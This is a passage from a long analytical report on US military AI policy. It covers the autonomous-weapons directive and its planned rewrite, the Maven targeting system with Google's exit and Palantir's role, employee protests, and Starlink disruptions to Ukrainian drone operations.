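Other requirements are more concrete. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and look for behaviour that nobody planned. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly. After later software changes, they must check that critical safety features still work. Operators must be able to understand the controls, see what the system is doing, and switch its functions on and off.

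The weapon must also complete its attacks within the period and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. The directive sets no maximum period or area, so operating over an ocean for a week could be acceptable if the commander intended it and the reviewers accepted the risk.

In the glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It does not mean never attacking. The Pentagon has decided to accept some risk of unintended attacks, and the policy is meant to manage that risk.

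### Approvals, exemptions and the waiver

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the armed forces. Before the weapon is fielded, or put into operational use, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

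Four groups of weapons do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect bases or crewed craft by intercepting sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target objects and not people;
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed craft, with the same limit on targets;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

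The second exemption clearly covers Phalanx and probably covers Patriot's automatic mode. A new air defence system with the weaknesses Patriot had in 2003 might therefore enter service without the senior review, although it would still need testing and a legal review.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials who take part in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense for a waiver. The directive does not define urgency or specify when a waiver ends. A waiver removes the two approvals and their accompanying checks, but not the general duties to test the weapon and review its legality.

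### One drone, step by step

Suppose a company offers the Army the radar-hunting drone. Army staff first classify it as autonomous, for the reason given above. The company could add a second mode in which an operator picks each vehicle from a video feed, but a drone with both modes would still need the review. The staff then check the exemptions. None applies, because the drone goes out to find targets instead of intercepting an attack, and because it carries explosive warheads.

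The Army sends its request to the Pentagon's policy office. The three officials check the design with help from the working group, which includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists. The officials ask whether a commander can set the square and the 30 minutes, and whether the drone stops when it reaches either limit. They also check for a test plan and a preliminary legal review.

The officials must also verify that the design and the plan for using it together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In doing so, they should discover that the drone cannot recognise a bus. The company could train it to do so, or the Army could forbid missions near roads, and either change might satisfy the directive.

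The directive does not require a continuous radio link, so a drone that loses contact to jamming at minute 15 may be able to continue within its limits. But one of the directive's ethical principles calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The officials would have to decide whether a timer satisfies that principle when nobody can reach the drone.

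If they approve, the company develops the drone and testers try it against decoys, civilian lorries and jamming. In the second review, the officials look at results instead of plans. The Army has to show that trained operators can use the drone with appropriate judgment, that someone will watch for changes that could cause failures, and that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. Lawyers also complete their review, and the officials can still refuse approval.

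Six months later, the company offers new software that lets the drone also attack missile launchers. If this substantially changes the set of targets and falls outside the original approval, the drone needs both reviews again. A small correction that reduces false alarms would probably need only testing. The directive gives no measure of "substantially", and the service that wants the upgrade must submit it for review.

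### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. Section 3(a) gave Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and required annual reviews after that. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the update as still pending.

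As of early December 2026, the 2023 version is the latest public text. Hegseth may have missed the deadline, or he may have signed an update that the Pentagon has not released, so it is not publicly known whether the rules have changed, or how.

Under the memorandum, the update must respect the chain of command and fit the White House's policy of "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It must also fit a requirement that AI systems be controllable, which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A weapon would meet that definition if an operator could watch it and step in, even if the operator did not approve any attack.

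Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth a week later. His letter, published by the Office of Senator Gallego (2026), asked six questions and requested answers by 26 June:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including friendly fire that results from software recommendations?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous weapons incidents to undermine American access to allied bases and airspace?
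- How is it balancing fast adoption against the risk that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into hitting friendly troops or civilians?
- What protects civilians in countries that host American forces?
- Has it briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory, and how often?
- Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group have staff for this?

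The questions about manipulation are the most original. Ordinary testing measures how often a weapon fails by accident, but an enemy who learns what makes it fail can trigger a failure on purpose, perhaps in a country whose government is already under pressure to expel American troops.

Supporters of faster fielding also appeal to the safety of soldiers. The memorandum presents AI as a way to protect American troops and make attacks more precise, and it blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" while competitors kept deploying their own systems. Another argument is that two senior reviews, repeated after every substantial change, suit a missile that stays in service for decades better than a cheap drone that has to change whenever the enemy finds a countermeasure. This is a good reason to make reviews quicker, and perhaps to approve a range of future changes in advance, but a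 weaker reason to drop the reviews. The memorandum does not name any weapon that the directive has delayed, and the waiver already covers urgent cases.

### The unreleased targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already revised a different document, its doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets. Officials approved the new version in April. Bloomberg reviewed it and reported on it in June, in a story NDTV republished as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine is unclassified but the Pentagon has not released it, though some accounts call it classified. The latest public edition dates from 2018.

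A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any.

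The doctrine predicts these systems but does not order anyone to build them. Directive 3000.09 already lets officials approve such weapons, so the doctrine does not overturn a ban. It still matters because the people who write targeting procedures now treat human initiation as a practice that the armed forces may abandon. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in response that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official was describing practice, and the directive sets a less strict standard.

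AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reported that Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He said people would first need confidence that it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered".

### The Senate's version

A defence secretary can rewrite a directive, but only Congress can change a law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules for autonomous weapons into its draft of the 2027 defence act, the annual bill that sets military policy. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a text that keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies much more of what it involves. Weapons would have to:

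- allow human supervision, and give the people in charge enough data to monitor them;
- include ways to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

The draft would also write the existing review process into law, create a central record of failures and near misses, and forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

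These rules would not ban autonomous weapons either, and the committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But they could affect the radar-hunting drone, because a machine that continues its mission after jamming cuts the link would be hard to square with a requirement that people be able to supervise it and intervene. Much would depend on the Pentagon's independent testing office, which would have to confirm that weapons work as expected. The administration has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

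The provisions have not become law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 50 to 46 on 14 July because such motions need 60 votes. The House passed its own version eight days later, 216 to 212. By mid-November committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under the Democratic majorities elected in November. Jack Reed is in line to chair the committee, which modelled its autonomy rules on a bill he co-wrote, so failure this winter might only delay the rules.

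### Project Agincourt and the new command

While Congress argued, Hegseth reorganised how the Pentagon buys and uses these weapons. On 30 September he announced Project Agincourt, which is to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer by 1 October 2027. He chose the name because he expects cheap drones to defeat expensive weapons, as English archers defeated a larger and better-armoured French army at Agincourt in 1415. Owen West, a former energy trader who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, leads the project with Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who has developed uncrewed systems.

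MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which West and Strasiser wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon buys in quantity. Companies would work directly with military units, and regional commanders would choose the mix of systems that suited them. Judging systems this way could reveal problems that laboratory tests would miss, and companies would have less to gain from a polished demonstration.

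But under Directive 3000.09, using an experimental weapon in combat already counts as fielding. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments but covers operational use, even of a prototype. Unless the unpublished update changes this, the drone would need both approvals, or a waiver, before a unit could see how it performs in battle. Success in battle would also be incomplete evidence, because a unit can easily count the radars it destroyed but may never learn that one of the vehicles it hit was a civilian lorry.

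The Autonomous Warfare Command is still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon intends to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January, and that Hegseth could delegate existing authorities if Congress does not pass new ones. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs a statute, but the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says existing law lets the president create one, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. That precedent makes the second view more convincing, although special powers over budgets and buying may still require legislation.

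The Senate draft would authorise a similar command, with its own budget and the authority to run operational tests. Running its own tests would speed up feedback, but the command would then be testing the same autonomous systems it is meant to field quickly. In early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that support for the command in the defence act was shaky. The money is also uncertain. Myers (2026) explained in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from a special budget bill that the Senate can pass by simple majority. On 5 December the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large bill of this kind was probably dead.

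### What the rules ask of companies

Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own offices and places no direct duty on companies. It affects them through contracts, testing and the risk that the Pentagon will reject their systems. The technology and its data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", which is difficult when a neural network has learned to recognise targets from thousands of images. If a company keeps its training data or code secret, auditors can see only what the contract entitles them to see.

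The company's engineers still make many decisions, usually including the choice of training images and the details of the recognition software. They may make most of these choices before any official reviews the weapon, because formal development begins only after a preliminary design exists. If a company builds a drone with its own money and then offers it to the Army, officials may first review it when it is nearly finished. They can still reject it, but asking for a different sensor at that stage is expensive.

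The directive also leaves open whether a supplier may impose stricter limits than the law does, which was the central question in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026. It also relies on the armed services knowing when a weapon's software changes, so that they can retest it. They can expect to know this about a missile in storage, but are less certain to know it about a model that a company hosts and updates itself. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prevent suppliers from materially modifying such systems without the government's knowledge and approval.

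## Project Maven: Google's withdrawal and Palantir's targeting platform

The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's flagship decision-support system. Officers use it to find targets and choose weapons for them. Because a person approves each strike, the system seems to fall outside Directive 3000.09. It grew out of Project Maven, which began as a way to spare analysts from watching drone video. Google was an early supplier but gave up the work in 2018 after its employees protested.

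### Drone video and the Google contract

Deputy Defense Secretary Bob Work founded Project Maven in April 2017. His memorandum set the aim of turning "the enormous volume of data available to DoD into actionable intelligence" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2018). Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* illustrates the problem with a 2022 statement by the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

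Google signed its Project Maven contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, who ran Google Cloud, later called it "limited" and said it covered drone footage and "low-res object identification using AI". The Pentagon used TensorFlow, Google's software for building machine-learning models. According to a ZDNet report listed in MacSurfer's *Google employee protest*, Google said the project was "for non-offensive uses only".

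That description was accurate only in a narrow sense. Labelling a lorry in a video hurts nobody, but an officer can use the label to decide what to bomb. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) recounts that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven, wanted AI to connect intelligence more closely with military operations. Google's employees had good reason to suspect that the work would go beyond labelling.

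The news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in March 2018. Employees then petitioned their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise that Google would never "build warfare technology". Fortune (2018) reported more than 3,000 signatures in April and about a dozen resignations by mid-May. Gizmodo (2018) put the signatures at nearly 4,000 and called the departures the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. According to Gizmodo, the protest seemed to have done little to sway the company.

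Google changed course within weeks, announcing on 7 June in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018) that it would honour its existing Maven contract but not seek another. This gave the Pentagon time to find other suppliers.

On the same day, Google published principles for its AI work. It promised not to build weapons, or any other technology whose main purpose or use was to injure people or "directly facilitate" their injury. It also ruled out surveillance that violated international norms. Google said it would continue to help the military with cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

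*Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) is critical of Google's principles, and their wording did leave room for dispute. Google could have argued that the principal purpose of recognising objects on video is to save analysts time, while the petitioners could have replied that it "directly facilitates" air strikes. Google's decision not to renew the contract settled the matter for Maven, but the principles alone might not have.

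### The companies that carried on

The Pentagon still had many suppliers after Google left. Probasco, a former Navy officer at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found at least 21 software and AI companies that had worked on the Maven Smart System, and her interviewees suggested there could be as many as 70. They included Amazon, Microsoft and IBM as well as small image-recognition firms such as Clarifai and CrowdAI. A contractor called ECS Federal recruited and managed the companies, and dropped them when necessary. Work ran in 90-day cycles, and the Pentagon sometimes gave several companies the same task to see whose software did best.

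Palantir, a data-analysis company, joined Project Maven shortly after Google left. It began as one of many suppliers under ECS and came to share the lead role as it became the main provider of the screens and workflow software that soldiers use. This gave it a stronger position than Google had held. The Pentagon can swap one image-recognition model for another without most users noticing, but to replace Palantir's platform it would have to move its data and retrain its staff.

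### From sensor data to a proposed strike

Suppose that staff officers are looking for an enemy radar vehicle, like the one the drone hunted in the two-kilometre square. CSIS's account, Probasco's study and the Pentagon's public demonstrations suggest that they would work through the platform roughly as follows:

1. The platform combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intelligence reports on one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data in 2024.
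2. Image-recognition models search the pictures and put a yellow box around anything that resembles a target.
3. An analyst checks the box and accepts or rejects the label. A few clicks turn an accepted label into a "detection" and send it to the officers who plan strikes.
4. The software proposes aircraft, missiles or guns that could hit the vehicle and ranks them. Officers can compare the time each would need, its distance and its fuel.
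5. An officer chooses an option, and the request goes up the chain of command for approval.
6. After the strike, analysts use the same sensors to assess the damage and store the result.

People make decisions at steps 3 and 5. Palantir relies on this when it says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets (*Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, Reuters story in Newsmax, 2026). This is a fair description of the formal procedure.

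By step 5, however, the software has already narrowed what the officers are likely to consider. It has picked a few images out of thousands of hours of recordings. The analyst can reject a wrong box but may never look where the software drew none. If the models recognise radar vehicles but not buses, a bus beside the target gets no label, and someone has to notice it unaided. The ranking also depends on what its designers chose to count. The map can show civilian populations as well as military forces, but if the designers favoured speed and short distances, a slower weapon that would endanger fewer people may appear further down the list.

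The platform has since come to include large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Officers can use them to ask questions in plain language, find patterns across thousands of detections and generate possible courses of action. The first was Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to remove in 2026. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran part of Maven, told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. A summary of a thousand detections is harder for an analyst to check than a single yellow box over a picture, because the analyst would have to open many of the detections and use up the time the summary was meant to save.

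In March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the whole sequence in public. He said officers had once moved detections by hand between eight or nine systems. A former senior defence official called a video of the demonstration an "extended Palantir commercial" and complained that viewers would wrongly conclude that AI was running the war with Iran, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). When DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon and Palantir how commands used the system, Palantir referred the question to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operational security.

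### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known evidence for the platform comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which helped develop it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers, programmers and testers practised finding targets, checking that they were lawful, assigning them to units and firing live rounds at practice targets.

Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of the US cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which many regard as the most efficient targeting cell in American military history. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 staff, while the corps used about 20. Army leaders hoped to let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour on which targets to choose or dismiss.

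The comparison measures efficiency. Probasco gives no rate of mistaken targets for either cell, and an exercise range has no resident civilians for the enemy to hide among. She set out to explain how the Army and its suppliers built the system, and left out operational details because the military still uses it. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Most of the interviewees had helped build the system or worked with it, so they had reasons to think well of it.

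Her staffing figure does not show how much work people outside the cell did. Palantir engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them the system, collected complaints and accompanied the corps on deployments abroad. A fair comparison would count these engineers and the companies' programmers at home.

The corps' leaders were less enthusiastic about the system than the headline figure suggests. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the corps' deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave it a "C".

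If 20 people split the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour equally and each decided alone, each person would have 72 seconds per target. In practice several people handle each target, so each would have less time. An analyst can dismiss an obviously wrong label in a few seconds. Estimating who might be inside a nearby house takes much longer, and the law requires attackers to take that care. The goal is therefore plausible if most decisions are quick rejections, but worrying if many are approvals.

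Probasco also observed that soldiers switched off an algorithm when they noticed it had become less accurate, which is more reassuring than the staffing ratio. On another occasion, they saw that changing weather had made a model less reliable and worked with its developers to improve it. Unlike Patriot's crews in 2003, these soldiers could question their software because they tested it often and could talk to the people who made it. That will be hard to preserve as the system spreads to users who have no contact with its developers.

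### Contracts, users and NATO

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly. In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* that the contract would extend the system to thousands of users at five commands. That September Palantir received a further $99.8 million to give all the armed services access, according to GovCon Wire's *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion* (2024). In May 2025 officials raised the ceiling of the first contract by $795 million, to nearly $1.3 billion, because they expected demand to grow (DefenseScoop, 2025).

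These figures are upper limits, not amounts the Pentagon has spent. A separate ten-year agreement with the Army, which combined 75 existing Palantir contracts for many kinds of software, also has an upper limit, set at $10 billion. For the 2027 budget year, the Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, the Joint Fires Network.

Tom's Hardware put the number of active Maven users at more than 20,000, four times as many as in March 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the "tens of thousands" that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, claimed when he spoke to Congress during 2024. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, as saying that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Mazol linked the growth to the war with Iran. Stanley said at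 the same event that Maven had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day, but these figures don't measure how many of the targets were correctly chosen.

NATO bought its own version in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters responsible for its military operations, and planned to start using it within 30 days, according to the reference article *Project Maven*. In September 2025 Britain announced a partnership with Palantir on military AI for decision-making and targeting, with possible work worth up to £750 million over five years. An ally that adopts the same platform can share a common picture of the battlefield with American forces, but it also comes to depend on the same company.

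In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record" by the end of September, which would give it its own line in the defence budget. He argued that this would bring rigorous testing and make clear who was accountable for the system's performance. Both would benefit software that had relied on temporary funding. But a former senior official warned in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) that Maven could lock the Pentagon into Palantir "for a decade" if it became the main platform for commanding forces. Probasco worried that the formal process might stifle the experimentation that had made Maven popular.

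Smaller purchases already show the dependence. The procurement database HigherGov lists a one-year Maven order from January 2026, worth up to $3.2 million, that the Army placed with Palantir without competition. The stated reason was that the government believed only one company could supply the product.

### Google returns to military work

Google had meanwhile rebuilt its business with the Pentagon, including a share of a $9 billion cloud programme. In February 2025 it removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. The new text commits it to "appropriate human oversight" and to "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", according to the Jersey Evening Post (2025).

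Google's *Responsible AI* said that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that democracies should lead its development amid global competition. Google would still weigh benefits against risks. AI's widespread use explains why a company might want more flexible rules for general products, but not why Google had to drop a rule about technology designed to injure people. The argument about competition is more relevant to weapons, since a democracy may need them to defend itself.

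On 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees asked Pichai to refuse to put Gemini, Google's main AI model, on the Pentagon's classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported that they included more than 20 directors and vice presidents. The organisers argued that the company could not enforce limits on work it was not allowed to see, so its only reliable protection was to decline all classified work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reported that Google signed the agreement within hours.

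The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures, roughly a quarter of the 2018 total. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) asked Laura Nolan (a different person), who had resigned from Google over Maven, why staff had lost influence. She pointed to layoffs, which make workers easier to intimidate and harder to organise, and to Google's decision to close many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Secrecy weakened their influence further. A DeepMind researcher said some colleagues did not know about the letter because management had never clearly announced the deal.

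Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* said that workers in Britain at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had voted to unionise and wanted an independent ethics body and a right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionise" at that stage, according to Outlook Business' *DeepMind Workers Revolt Against Google's Pentagon Partnership* (2026). Both statements could be true if union members had voted among themselves but no formal ballot of all staff had followed.

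Others resigned, including a Google director in June and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori left because of existing military contracts rather than fears of an AI apocalypse. She came to think that petitions were too weak. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza* (HR NEWS) quoted her as saying, "We should have gone on strike this year."

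### Did Google's refusal change anything?

One reading of this history is that a company's refusal changes only which company does the work. Google left Maven to avoid contributing to weapons, but Maven became a much more powerful targeting system without it. Other companies were keen to take part, and some started before they had a contract or accepted a loss, so Google's exit probably did not raise the price much. Google later returned to military work. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, eight other companies soon had agreements for classified work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon*. A company that leaves also gives up whatever influence it had over the design.

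The opposing reading is that refusals delay military projects, make them more expensive and set norms that outlast a single contract. There is little evidence that Google's withdrawal delayed Maven in 2018. CSIS calls the programme's early history "turbulent", but Palantir joined soon afterwards, and nobody has shown how much further the work would have advanced with Google's help.

There is better evidence that the protest affected norms. Google kept its public promise on weapons for more than six years, and in 2026 DeepMind staff were still asking the company to restore it. The protest also gave later employees a precedent and a method. But Google's management could drop the norm without asking anyone outside the company, and the norm did not bind Palantir.

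The first reading fits Maven better, mainly because other companies could replace what Google supplied. A refusal has more force when the supplier is hard to replace. Claude, for example, was the first advanced language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that he could not "turn on a few other models that easily". Palantir may now be even harder to replace, but it has built much of its business on this work and shows no sign of wanting to leave.

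Another difficulty for employees is that nobody elected them to decide what an army may use. They can answer that they are withholding their own labour and that the Pentagon remains free to hire someone else. That is a good reply to the charge that they are usurping the government's authority, but it also concedes that their protest cannot control how the military fights. They had the most influence in 2018, when they knew what Google was building and the company feared losing them. Classified contracts keep employees from knowing what they are building, and layoffs have made companies less afraid of losing them.

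Refusals also prompt the government to rely less on any one company. After the dispute with Anthropic, Michael said that the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded with any one model". If he succeeds, the next company that refuses will be easier to replace.

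## Ukraine: Starlink, jamming and drones that guide themselves

Project Maven continued without Google because other companies could do the same work, but Ukraine has no such substitute for Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. A drone operator needs a link to receive video from the drone and send it commands. SpaceX can cut a Starlink link by changing a setting, and Russian jammers can drown out an ordinary radio. Both dangers give Ukraine a reason to build drones with software that can take over part of the operator's job and finish an attack without the link.

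### What Starlink does at the front

Ukrainian troops use Starlink to direct drones, gather intelligence and stay in contact where they have no other secure network, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). They have tens of thousands of terminals along the front, according to *Starlink* (2026), an account in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος of an article from the Ukrainian defence outlet Oboronka. A drone that carries a terminal resists jamming, so its operator can keep controlling it in real time.

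Starlink antennas let operators steer sea drones and watch video to classify targets, according to Sidharth Kaushal, a researcher quoted in RUSI's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service in Ukraine* (2025). If the connection fails, no human can check what the drone is approaching.

### Crimea and Kherson in 2022

Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk described Ukrainian sea drones that approached the Russian fleet off Crimea, lost their connection and washed ashore. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage. Musk replied that SpaceX had not deactivated anything. He said that Ukrainian officials had made an emergency request for coverage as far as Sevastopol, and that he had refused because agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war" (Fortune, 2023). Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy,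 answered that the surviving ships went on to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities (Firstpost, 2023).

Isaacson then corrected his account. The Washington Post, which had published an extract, added a correction, reproduced by The Daily Wire, saying that Musk had disabled coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast before the attack began and refused when the Ukrainians asked him to turn it on. So Musk did not cut coverage during the attack, but the owner of a company still decided whether a military operation could go ahead. His defence is reasonable. He says nobody at SpaceX had promised coverage there, and a company that extends its network for an attack comes close to taking part in it.

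The Kherson allegation is more serious because it concerns a service that troops were already using. In July 2025 Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a Starlink shutdown in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. The Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports* places part of the outage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops. Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, according to RBC-Ukraine. Michael Nicolls, a senior engineer, reportedly said, "We have to do this." Reuters relied on three unnamed people, and SpaceX called the report inaccurate. Ukraine recaptured Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November 2022, so the shutdown, if it happened as described, did not decide the campaign.

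### What the Pentagon's contract changed

In June 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was paying SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine, but did not publish the terms. Ukrainian drone units came to rely on Starshield, the version SpaceX sells to governments. The US government buys it and gives Ukraine access on terms that are largely classified, according to UA.News' *Himes may not support SpaceX funding over Starshield disruptions* (2026). Financial Express' *Elon Musk defends Starlink restrictions in Ukraine* reports that a source told Fox News the arrangement was due to run until 15 May 2027.

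In 2022 SpaceX could decide where Starlink would work. The Pentagon's contract gave it a legal claim to the service it was paying for, but SpaceX still ran the satellites and the software. Ukraine uses the service but isn't the buyer, so it depends on Washington to enforce the terms and needs its goodwill to extend them. Zelenskyy said his Defence Ministry had sought American approval, and more than $1 billion, to use Starlink over Russian territory, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump's Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*.

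No contract can rule out ordinary failures either. On 24 July 2025 a fault in SpaceX's internal software took Starlink down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including for Ukrainian units along the front.

### Blocking Russian terminals

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but Russian troops obtained terminals through other countries and began fitting them to attack drones at the end of 2025. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) describes how a Russian unit called Rubikon used video-guided drones to hunt moving vehicles on the Ukrainian army's main supply road in western Donbas.

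Ukraine asked SpaceX for help, and both acted within days. First, SpaceX cut off any ordinary terminal in Ukraine that moved faster than a set speed, which The Insider gives as 90 km/h and Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος as 72 km/h. Ukrainian military terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield. Then, on 2 February 2026, Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced a "whitelist" under which owners had to register their terminals with the Ukrainian state and SpaceX would disconnect any that were unregistered.

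A source in Ukraine's General Staff said that Russian attacks fell in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Russia's Defence Ministry angered pro-war Russian bloggers by claiming that its drone units had lost no effectiveness, according to blue News (2026). Some of those bloggers had already complained of massive outages. Their complaints are better evidence than either government's statement, because the bloggers had no interest in making their own side look weak.

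Ukraine chose which terminals should work, but only SpaceX could enforce that choice. The episode also showed that SpaceX could impose a speed limit across a whole country almost immediately.

### The speed limit of October 2026

Overnight on 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones using Starshield began to lose their connection whenever they flew faster than 160 km/h, and nobody had warned the Ukrainian forces. *Elon Musk shifts the blame for throttling Starshield in Ukraine*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that drones worth millions of dollars drifted until they crashed. Meduza reported that the threshold fell to between 60 and 80 km/h the next day before rising again.

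The United States was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries, but Cybernews' *Who cut Ukraine's Starshield access, disrupting drone defense?* points out that Ukraine does not use Starlink for those raids. The limit hampered medium-range strikes on Russian supply lines and the drones that intercept incoming Russian ones, so any pressure it was meant to put on Ukraine over the refineries was indirect.

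No one accepted responsibility for limiting Starshield, and the accounts conflict:

- Musk first said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so limits were up to the military and ultimately the president. On 24 October he accused Ukraine of breaking the terms of commercial Starlink by using it for offensive drone strikes, and added: "That loophole was closed last week."
- Two American officials and a Western one told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House, in a story carried as The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*.
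- President Trump said, "it wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon." He later said he had asked Musk to lift the limits, according to Kent, Gak and Tanno, in *Musk accuses Ukraine of violating Starlink's terms of service*.
- Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the Pentagon sold and operated the service, but also that "We cannot direct a private company."
- An American government source told The Economist that the decision bypassed the Pentagon, and that SpaceX partly restored the service only after the Pentagon sent it a notice of non-compliance.

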